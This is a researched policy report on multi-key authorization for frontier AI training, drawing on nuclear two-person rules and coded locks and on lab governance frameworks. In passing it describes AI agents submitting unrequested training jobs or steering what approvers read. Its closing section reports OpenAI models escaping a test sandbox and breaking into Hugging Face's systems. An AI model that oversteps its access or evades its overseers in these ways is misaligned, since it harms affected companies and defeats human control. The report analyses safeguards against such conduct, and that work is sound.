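# Multi-party authorization for frontier AI training runs

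## What would a multi-key rule for AI training require?

Multi-party authorization for AI training is a proposed safeguard that would require several separate parties to approve a very large training computation before it could start or grow. It is modeled on the two-person rules and coded locks used for nuclear weapons, and it has not yet been put into practice.

Suppose an AI developer wants to start its largest training run yet. An engineer writes a job description that specifies the code, the data, the number of chips, and a limit on total computation. An ordinary cluster (thousands of specialized chips that work together as one machine) starts the job when the engineer submits this description. Under a multi-key rule, the cluster holds the job and sends the description to five keyholders. The job starts only after three of them sign, however senior the person who submitted it.

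A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and other data, and later reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The order also covered cloud companies that hosted clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second,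 according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A cluster rated at exactly that speed would need at least eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could attempt a frontier run, and each only once or twice a year. At that rate, requiring three signatures per run would add little work, but the burden would be heavy if the rule also covered every mid-sized experiment.

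A keyholder is a person or body whose approval counts towards authorizing the run. The approval is usually a digital signature. Each keyholder has a private key, a long secret number, which software combines with the job description to produce the signature. The cluster then checks the signature using the matching public key. The check fails if the description has been altered since signing, so a keyholder approves one particular run rather than the developer in general. "Three of five" is an example of a k-of-n threshold, in which any k of the n keyholders are enough. A three-of-five rule lets a run proceed despite two refusals, whereas under a five-of-five rule a single refusal blocks it.

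### The failures it is meant to prevent

A chief executive who fears that a rival is ahead could order a training run over the objections of the company's own safety staff. A rogue employee could launch one quietly and label it routine work. An outsider with stolen credentials could do the same. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with access to a company's tools, could submit a training job that nobody had asked for.

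In all of these cases, one person or one login is enough to start the run. Under a three-of-five rule, the thief has to steal three keys, which are ideally held by people who work in different places and store them on different devices. The executive has to persuade people who may say no. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mainly argues for the idea on the grounds that it makes it harder for a lone actor to take a step whose harms fall on everyone else. The paper also expects fewer human errors and clearer accountability, since a signature records who agreed.

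The AI agent is the hardest participant to fit into the scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites documented misbehaviour by current models, both in the lab and in real-world use, as evidence that today's training methods do not produce agents that people could safely trust with much greater capabilities. An agent with one set of credentials could not authorize a run by itself. But if the same agent drafts the job description, it controls what the keyholders read before they sign, and a keyholder who signs without checking carefully would let the job through.

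The rule also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the keyholders share. If all five wrongly believe a run is safe, they will all sign and the run will go ahead.

### Three versions: company, national and interstate

The failures the rule can catch depend on who holds the keys. In the company version, the developer's staff hold all the keys. In the national version, outside bodies in the same country, such as a regulator or an auditor, hold some of them. In the interstate version, governments hold them, and a run in one country may need signatures from other countries.

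The company version is the closest to existing practice. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Anthropic wants this pattern for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and notes that large technology companies already use it widely to reduce insider risk. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 Standard, a set of stricter safeguards for its more capable models, lists two-party authorization among the measures that protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.

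These precedents are partial because they govern only who may access a system or copy a file. An engineer with approved access might still be free to start a training run of any size. A company could close that gap by requiring a second and third approval for the launch itself, which would deal with the rogue employee, the thief and the agent. It would work less well against the executive, because keyholders who owe their jobs to the person asking for their signature are poorly placed to refuse.

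The national version addresses that weakness by giving keys to people whom the executive cannot dismiss. For a domestic scheme, Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and add that keyholders should have an incentive to judge the run's risk accurately. This condition is hard to meet, because an auditor who depends on the developer for fees has a reason to approve the run, and a regulator who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful models has a reason to refuse it.

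Even a well-designed national scheme leaves the state unchecked. A government in a race with a rival could pressure its own regulator and auditors until enough of them signed. The interstate version addresses this case, but it is also the most technically demanding, because the party with a motive to break the lock is a state that physically holds the chips.

### Reviews, licences and off-switches

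An advisory safety review can involve as many people as a multi-key rule and still leave the decision with the developer. Belfield describes a form of review in which the developer submits a structured case, before a frontier run, that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power plant does, and independent assessors comment on it. However good their comments are, a developer who disagrees can still start the run, because the cluster will accept the job without the assessors' approval.

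A licence from a single regulator binds the developer. Belfield thinks reviews could in time grow into pre-approval of particular runs, similar to what regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A multi-key rule differs in requiring more than one office to agree. With a single regulator, a mistake or political pressure in that office is enough to get a run approved or blocked.

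Recent American arguments about licensing concern the release of models, which comes after training. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to let the state block or reverse a deployment if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. But a model blocked from release already exists and could be stolen, which is one of Belfield's reasons for wanting scrutiny before training.

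An emergency off-switch acts on chips that are already running. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that a reliable off-switch has to work through permission that expires. Each chip needs an operating licence, a signed and time-limited permission, and it stops or slows down when nobody renews the licence. They point out that the owner could block a stop signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the chips. Blocking messages would not keep a licensed chip running, because it needs a renewal that the owner cannot forge.

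Like a licence, a multi-key rule blocks training by default, since a run cannot start without enough signatures. The two are easy to combine. If the keyholders' approval expired after a month, the developer would have to return to them during a long run, and they could take account of what the partly trained model could already do. A licence becomes a multi-key rule when it requires signatures from several independent bodies instead of one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence from any one of several governments might be enough, or that chips might require signatures from a majority of them or from all. Accepting any one government's licence adds no restraint, because a developer refused by one government could ask another.

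### How the proposal developed

The fullest early statement of the idea is in a February 2024 survey of twelve ways to govern AI through computing power, by Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. They called multiparty control of training runs, one of the twelve, a "speculative proposal, which may be justified only in extreme scenarios", and said they disagreed about which of the twelve, if any, would be desirable.

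Their sketch divides control over starting a workload among several parties through digital votes and vetoes. Engineers would modify the chips and their software so that processing begins only when all parties have cryptographically signed the workload. Because every party must sign, any one of them can veto. The paper warns that a rule that restrains a reckless developer also gives great power to each body that can refuse, and it cites cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked the goals they were supposed to serve. A k-of-n threshold below unanimity reduces this problem, but a bloc of keyholders can still obstruct.

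The paper raises two further difficulties. The first is that keyholders need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be trade secrets. The paper suggests that developers might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the facts behind it, but presents this as a matter for research. The second is that central control over the most capable systems could lose much of the inventiveness of an open market unless many people could build on the results.

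Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in his own paper that September. The agreement would be a non-proliferation treaty for advanced AI chips. He placed multiparty control in its third phase, after chip registries and random audits, because the hardware would take time to develop. Like the survey, his paper compares multiparty control to distributing a veto, but it stresses that the mechanism would discourage smuggling. A smuggled chip is of little use for a frontier run if the run needs signatures that the smuggler cannot get.

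In 2025 a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA applied the idea to relations between states. The study concerns "flexHEGs", AI chips sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The first part, by Petrie and colleagues, lists approval by several states for large new training runs as an option if gentler measures fail to calm a dangerous rivalry. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), treats it as a mutual veto. In the simplest form, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. A veto aimed only at runs that push the frontier would be more precise but, according to the study, harder to implement. States would not be expected to use the veto often. It is meant to provide leverage, so that a country that has fallen behind could press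 the leader to slow down or share its technology.

The same study also describes how governments could use multiple signatures to approve a rulebook for the chips instead of each run. The chips would then enforce the rules automatically, for instance by refusing to train any model above a set amount of computation unless it passed certain safety checks. This would keep foreign officials out of individual decisions. But it requires a program that can tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one by technical features alone, which the study says may not be entirely feasible. Approving each run separately leaves that judgement to people, which brings delay and politics into the decision.

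In the most recent technical assessment, published in April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware-level mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. He rated multiparty control of training runs as speculative, meaning that it has no clear path to implementation, and reported that no prototype exists. He rated hardware off-switches as requiring R&D, and licensing that relies on regulatory reporting as currently deployable.

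Ansari's rating of this mechanism rests on only three published sources, by Sastry and colleagues, Belfield, and Petrie and colleagues, and Belfield is an author of two of them. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more conservative assessment. The rating also covers cryptographic control in the form those papers imagine, with outside bodies or governments as signatories. It is of little use for judging a company that adds a second and third approval to its own job-submission software, which looks like a much smaller engineering task.

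Ansari lists four open design questions. One is key management. Keyholders will lose keys, and whoever can issue replacements could issue themselves the three needed to authorize a run on the three-of-five cluster. Another is what should happen when a keyholder does not respond. An attacker who cuts off the keyholders' communications can start a run if silence counts as consent, or stop a legitimate one if it counts as refusal. The other two are how to choose the signatories and how much delay the approvals would add. Delay seems the least serious of the four for the initial launch, because a run that takes months can wait a day to begin. Cryptography cannot settle the choice of signatories, which is a political decision about who gets power over the developer.

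## How do nuclear two-person rules and code locks work, and how far does the comparison hold?

Sastry and colleagues offer nuclear weapons as the precedent for multi-party control of training runs. The United States protects these weapons with both a rule for people and a technical lock. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and operating them takes two authorized people. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on the weapon system that prevents arming or launch until somebody enters the right code.

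Sastry and colleagues confuse code locks with two-person rules when they describe PALs as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a weapon. A PAL checks only the code, so one person who knows it can open the lock. The confusion has some basis in history, because a few early locks had a five-number combination that two people could split, each learning two numbers of their own and sharing the middle one. But the need for two people came from how the numbers were divided, and a thief who learned all five could have opened the lock alone.

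A multi-key rule for training combines features of a code lock and a two-person rule. Each keyholder's private key is a code, and the k-of-n threshold sets how many keyholders must approve. The rule is therefore vulnerable both to collusion, which can defeat a two-person rule, and to leaked codes, which can defeat a lock.

### A Minuteman launch, step by step

Minuteman missiles stand in underground silos, and crews of two officers control them from underground launch control centers. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command at Princeton University, had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. His *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) describes how an order reaches those crews.

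1. The president confers with advisers over a secure line and picks a war plan. A military aide who is always nearby carries the plans in a satchel, the "football". If an enemy attack seems to be under way, the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, may have as little as 30 seconds to explain the options.
2. The Pentagon war room asks the president for a secret code, the "biscuit", to confirm who is speaking.
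3. The war room sends a launch order straight to the crews. It contains the war plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the missiles and another code that authenticates the order.
4. The two officers open a safe that has two locks. Each of them can open only one. Inside are sealed authenticators, which are envelopes with codes in them, and both officers must agree that the code in the order matches the code in the envelope.
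5. They set the unlock code on a panel and turn a switch, after which the missiles will accept a launch command.
6. Each officer puts a launch key into a slot, and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second launch control center must also check the order and turn its own two keys.

Blair estimated that the crew's part takes little more than a minute and that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Similarly, on submarines, the captain and the executive officer must both accept the order as valid, and some of the keys are in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the order.

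Each launch center has a two-of-two threshold, since both officers must turn their keys and either can stop that crew by refusing. The key slots are far enough apart that turning both keys takes two people. Digital signatures don't guarantee that two people took part, because someone who had copied two private keys could sign twice from the same laptop. Storing the private keys on separate devices gives similar protection only if the keys can't be copied off those devices.

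The sequence also depends on trusting an intermediary. Blair points out that the war room and its backup command centers hold all the codes in the launch order. When the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the president, but the match confirms only that it came from someone with the war room's codes. An AI scheme would have the same gap if the developer's server collected the keyholders' votes and sent the cluster a single message saying the run was approved. To avoid this, the cluster would have to check each keyholder's signature itself.

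### Screening the crews

A second person adds little if they cannot tell what the first is doing. Air Force policy therefore requires both members of a pair to know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other, so a guard who happened to be in the room would not count.

The Defense Department also screens people for nuclear duty through its Personnel Reliability Program. Officials review a candidate's background, medical history and conduct before certifying them, and supervisors keep monitoring them afterwards. A commander can remove someone from nuclear duty if, for example, heavy drinking raises doubts about their judgement.

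In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), his testimony to a US Senate committee, Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver divides nuclear control into hardware, such as the locks; software, by which he means the rules about who gets the codes; and "wetware", the people. He ranks wetware as most important, followed by software and then hardware. When officials reviewed the system in the past, they found faulty rules and human problems more often than faulty equipment.

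Crews did not always follow the two-person rule. According to Blair (2015), Minuteman crews slept on shift for years, leaving one officer effectively alone at the controls, and the Air Force knowingly ignored this. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Some were deliberate violations of safety rules, but the list also includes mechanical faults in handling equipment, so the total is a poor measure of how often the two-person rule failed.

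Screening of this kind is meant to identify people who are unstable, careless or disloyal. It doesn't cover financial interest in the decision, because a launch officer gains nothing by launching. An employee of an AI company may hold shares that rise in value if the next model succeeds, so a keyholder there could pass every check the Air Force makes and still have a strong reason to approve a training run.

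### Where the coded locks came from

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in several allied countries in Europe. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched the history of nuclear code locks (PALs), writes in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Congress wanted to keep American control of weapons that were physically in allied hands. France seemed politically unstable, and the prospect of German access to nuclear weapons alarmed the Soviet Union. The Pentagon was concerned about short-range weapons it wanted to place close to the West German border, where Soviet-led forces might overrun them within days or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission.

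In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks only for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Its title was "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", according to a transcription on Interhack (*National Security Action Memorandum 160*).

Bellovin's conclusion that the locks were a defence against physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers is a little too strong, at least for American troops in general. His own example of the desperate junior officer is evidence against it, and his slides from an August talk (Bellovin, 2004) list rogue or pressured US troops among those a PAL is meant to stop, while naming allies as the original motive. Kennedy's science adviser also wrote, in a memorandum supporting the order, that the equipment would deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons.

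The locks spread slowly. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found in 1974 that some short-range weapons still lacked them. In 1981 roughly half of the American arsenal still had only mechanical locks. The Navy did not finish fitting PALs until 1996 or 1997, about 35 years after Kennedy's order.

### How a PAL resists guessing and tampering

Early electronic code locks on nuclear weapons took a four-digit code, and someone trying one every five seconds could test all 10,000 possibilities in about fourteen hours. Later versions took six digits and locked up after a few wrong attempts. With ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a one in 100,000 chance of success. The most recent versions take twelve digits and disable the weapon after repeated failures. Making it usable again is believed to require returning it to the factory.

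A thief might instead try to bypass the lock. If it is only a switch in a circuit, someone can cut it out and join the wires. Designers responded by encrypting some of the settings that a weapon needs to detonate properly, so that the right code supplies missing information as well as closing a switch. A thief who bypasses such a lock still lacks that information, so the weapon won't detonate properly. If somebody cuts into the casing, the weapon may also destroy some of its own parts, or set off its conventional explosives in a way that wrecks it without a nuclear explosion. Much of this is classified, so public descriptions of modern PALs rest partly on inference. Building comparable tamper resistance into AI chips would be a separate engineering problem.

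A PAL can also keep a government from using weapons located on its soil. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but no operational control of it, because the weapons depended on Russian-controlled locks and a Russian command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to have the weapons destroyed, so the episode doesn't show how long the locks would have held against a state determined to break them.

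Canada's 1963 arrangement with the United States comes closer to multi-party authorization as AI researchers use the term. Canada accepted American warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles under dual-key control, a two-of-two rule that required both governments to agree before anyone could fire them. In Ukraine, by contrast, Russia controlled the locks and did not need Ukraine's consent for anything they governed.

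### The always/never dilemma and the code of eight zeros

A lock that reliably prevents unauthorized use may also prevent authorized use. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Deterrence requires that a country always be able to strike back, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who expects the arsenal to fail has a reason to attack first. Safety requires that nobody ever use a weapon by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which made retaliation more certain but allowed more people to decide to use them.

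In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claims that the technical locks on Minuteman missiles in the 1960s were worthless, because the unlock code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The military's fear that a lock would fail at the wrong moment may explain why the code was so simple and so widely known.

The Air Force denied this, saying in a document for Congress that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair answered with evidence from the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches sat at eight zeros under normal conditions. A crew might have changed the setting before a launch, but the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a code, only one for turning the enabling switch. A step for entering an unlock code first appears in the manual of March 1978, after Strategic Air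 Command had replaced the panels in 1977.

Strategic Air Command's own history of 1977, which Blair quotes, is harder to dismiss. It describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers so that crews could no longer launch independently. Whatever the digits were, the crews evidently had the code in the room until then. The Air Force's sentence might still be true in the narrow sense that nobody ever fired a Minuteman in war, but it is misleading as a description of the safeguard.

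Bellovin thinks Blair was wrong to call the Minuteman lock a PAL. Bellovin uses the term for a lock inside the warhead, behind its tamper-resistant barrier, whereas the Minuteman code belonged to a "use control system" that governed the missile. The official American definition of a PAL is broader and covers devices attached to a weapon system that prevent launching. Under either definition, the episode is not evidence of how the codes inside warheads were set. The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction would keep it from using its weapons.

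The 1977 change was partly meant to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, and those that remained would have to work more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. This relaxed the two-person rule, and the Air Force compensated by requiring a code from outside. That it used one safeguard to make up for weakening the other is another reason to treat them as separate.

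### Nobody holds the second key to the president's decision

The president alone decides whether to launch Minuteman missiles, but every later step involves at least two people. The president is expected to consult advisers but needs nobody's consent, and Blair notes that even the defense secretary has no formal part in confirming the order. The military checks that the order is genuine, but nobody except the president has the authority to decide whether it is sensible.

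In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman officer and asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from training and, after a board of inquiry, discharged him in 1975. Its position was that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful, but Hering replied that he did need to know because he was a human being.

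Officers might still resist. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that submarine captains are expected to make contact if an unexpected order seems out of character, and quotes one former captain who would have insisted on a justification in peacetime. During Watergate, Schlesinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with him before carrying out strange orders from Nixon. Blair thinks such resistance is too unreliable. Crews receive the order directly from the war room at the same time as senior commanders do, so a general who objects would probably be too late.

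Singh's *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2018) classes the nuclear arrangements of the United States, Britain, France and North Korea as highly centralized, and those of China, Israel, India and Pakistan as more collective. According to *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, almost every nuclear state claims some form of two-person rule, and many, though not the United States, give an important role to a defense minister or a military chief. The details are often unclear.

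In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed a check on the president's decision itself, an idea they developed further in 2018. Before the United States could use nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Designated substitutes could act for either. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack, when there might be no time for it. Betts and Waxman argue that it would restrain a reckless president, protect against forged orders, and give officers a clear legal basis for refusing an uncertified order.

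Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, but warned that the attorney general would be a rubber stamp unless lawyers worked out firm guidelines beforehand. Singh also preferred agreement within the executive branch to a role for Congress, which he feared would bring deadlock and weaken deterrence. But the president appoints both certifying officials and can dismiss them. Congress is independent but slow and divided. The Arms Control Association describes another option, which would require the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree. The president cannot fire the speaker, who may belong to the opposing party.

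An AI company choosing between insiders and outsiders as keyholders would face much the same trade-off.

### Testing the comparison

Launch officers compare two codes, and both can see whether they match. The largest difference is that a keyholder for a training run has to judge whether it is too dangerous, with no reference answer to check against, so two competent people can read the same evidence and disagree.

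In an AI scheme, software would do the launch officers' job by checking the signatures. The keyholders' job would be closer to the president's, which is the one point in the American system where no second person has to agree. Decades of experience with launch crews are therefore poor evidence about whether several people judge risk better than one. Even under Betts and Waxman's proposal, the two officials would certify that the order was authentic and legal, not that the attack was wise. Laboratory experiments on paired checking are more relevant to AI keyholders than the experience of launch crews.

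An AI authorization scheme can allow more time for decisions than a nuclear one. A missile from the other side of the world can arrive in 30 minutes and one from a nearby submarine in 15, and Blair writes that a president under apparent attack may have six minutes or less to deliberate. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have days or weeks in some scenarios, but the system has to work in the fastest case. A training run lasts for months, and a developer can usually pause it, save the partly trained model and resume later. Feaver argues that the best nuclear reforms give people more time to think, and an AI scheme could have that time from the start.

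This also weakens the "always" side of the dilemma. A nuclear force may fail completely if it fails once at the wrong moment, but a training run that the keyholders wrongly refuse can start a week later. If a developer has reserved 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, each day of delay costs $4.8 million unless the chips have other work to do. That is a reason to schedule reviews early, but it is far less serious than losing the ability to deter a nuclear attack.

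The "always" argument becomes strong again if a government believes it is racing a rival. Officials may then say that any delay could be decisive, and keyholders could face the kind of pressure that Blair calls "jamming", in which the procedure itself pushes the president towards a quick yes. An inaccurate report about a rival's progress could have a similar effect to a false warning of incoming missiles, but AI keyholders would normally have time to check the report.

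Requests to train are also far more common than orders to launch. On a normal day, an attempt to launch a Minuteman means something has gone badly wrong, but legitimate training jobs start all the time, and a dangerous one may look like the rest. Unlike launch officers, who prepare for an order they hope never to receive, AI keyholders would probably approve most of the requests they saw, which would prepare them poorly for the rare one they should refuse.

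Copying is a further problem. A thief who takes a nuclear warhead takes its PAL as well, but someone who copies a model's weights to another cluster leaves the lock behind and can continue the training there. In Bellovin's distinction, a use control system on a missile can stop a launch but offers no protection once somebody has removed the warhead. A multi-key rule on a cluster has the same limit. It can prevent a run from starting on that cluster, but it does not protect a model that has already been copied elsewhere. Unlike the weights, the chips are physical objects that keyholders could guard.

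The United States put PALs on its own weapons on President Kennedy's orders, but the people who had to work with the locks were less keen on them. According to *When your security is too secure*, a November 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted the military. A company adopting a multi-key rule would start from a similar position, with management that wants the rule and engineers who may find it a nuisance.

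Locks are harder to impose on an owner who doesn't want them. When the United States considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials worried that it might contain a hidden switch that would let the Americans disable Pakistan's weapons. A country asked to accept foreign locks on its AI chips would have the same worry, and with better reason, since the purpose of the locks would be to let others disable the chips. The best nuclear parallel for such a scheme is the original PALs, which were on American weapons in allied countries. The United States built those weapons and could supply them only with locks inside, and a chip-exporting country could do the same with the chips it sells abroad. The parallel fails for a country that makes its own chips, because no outsider can require it to install the locks.

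### What carries over to training runs

The history of the Minuteman is a reason to test the lock actually in place. For years while McNamara ran the Defense Department, launch crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles. An auditor of an AI cluster should read the approval policy and also submit a large job with too few signatures to see whether the cluster refuses it. This test would take little effort and would expose the equivalent of a code of eight zeros, such as an approval key that someone had stored in the job-submission software to save time.

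In its 1977 repair, Strategic Air Command took the code out of the launch control center, so the crew could not launch without a message from outside, even if they all agreed. The same principle applies to a training cluster, whose staff should not be able to obtain enough keys within their own building to authorize a run. The national and interstate versions would meet this requirement by design. A company could partly meet it by giving one key to a board member or an outside trustee.

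Strict controls can also backfire. In what Feaver calls a "paradox of control," tighter restrictions by senior commanders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand. Similarly, engineers who wait three days for permission to restart a crashed run will look for a way to avoid asking. They would have less reason to do so if the rule covered only a few very large decisions and the original approval included routine restarts.

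The Air Force's definition of a valid pair is also worth copying. Each keyholder should understand the run well enough to notice when something in the request is wrong, which rules out some people who might otherwise be chosen for their rank or independence. That understanding may itself depend on AI-generated material. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially under stress. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, since leaders may not realize how much it has shaped what they read. AI keyholders would need the same disclosure whenever a model had drafted material they were asked to approve.

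Finally, a multi-key rule at an AI company has to bind the chief executive too. The American nuclear system requires two people to turn the keys but lets the president alone order a launch. It was designed this way to keep civilians in control and allow a fast response, and neither reason applies to an AI company.

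## Who can start or stop a frontier training run today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can apparently each start a frontier training run without asking anyone outside the company. At OpenAI the chief executive has the final say, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one senior employee. Both companies stopped or postponed training in 2026, but no outsider appears to have ordered this, and neither appears to need an outsider's consent to resume.

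### OpenAI: advisers recommend and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so a newer version may have replaced the one described here.

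Under the 2025 version, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model's test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. Company leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and they can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A run can therefore go ahead even if the group recommends against it. OpenAI did not name the members in the framework, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders could not easily judge how independent they were.

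The board of directors has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a run starts by default and continues unless the directors find out about it and act. Under a multi-key rule, the run would need their approval to start.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly concerns the release of models. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and further safeguards before release. The framework requires OpenAI to stop training only if a model reaches the Critical level, for example if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes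 that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends.

OpenAI had to apply this instruction in August 2026. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still paused but that some training and evaluation already met the company's new security requirements. Running that work complied with the framework only if the new requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard, which the framework left OpenAI to judge.

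OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes additional safety reviews that a model needs before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to release to the public. Training belongs to the research stage, so the first of these reviews comes too late to prevent a run from starting. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that consulting the group is optional. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but this requirement is only a check if somebody can reject the documents.

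### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, comes closer to a two-key rule. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves "relevant" development decisions, so on paper the power covers training as well as release.

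On paper this is a two-of-two threshold, but it may not work like one. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two keyholders, and the officer works for the company that the other keyholder runs. The reports are also due on a regular schedule rather than at the start of each run. They must cover released models and the riskiest models in internal use, but not models that Anthropic has yet to train.

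Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. The exception is when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but wants to go ahead because competitors' models pose much of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust then all have to agree, which is the closest either company's written rules come to multi-party authorization. The weakness of this rule is that the policy names nobody outside management to judge whether the argument played a major part, and management can avoid the extra approvals by giving a different justification.

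OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but the framework does not require board approval. The companies differ similarly on changes to the rules themselves. At Anthropic, the two executives propose a change and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, a proposed change goes through the same process as other decisions, in which the chief executive decides unless the board steps in.

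Anthropic has also promised to delay development if no competitor is close and it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases a pause is voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

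Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, with internal controls that even a company's chief executive cannot get around once AI systems can do the work of its research staff. These controls would govern how people inside the company use the models rather than who approves training runs. Anthropic does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not.

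Google DeepMind relied on internal councils under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised. When tests showed that a model was approaching a dangerous capability, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to approve a response plan. A model that had reached such a capability could be generally released only after an internal body accepted the safety argument. This approval is stronger than OpenAI's advisory recommendations, but the councils belong to Google, and they approved the plan and the release, not the start of training.

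### Who held the switch in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

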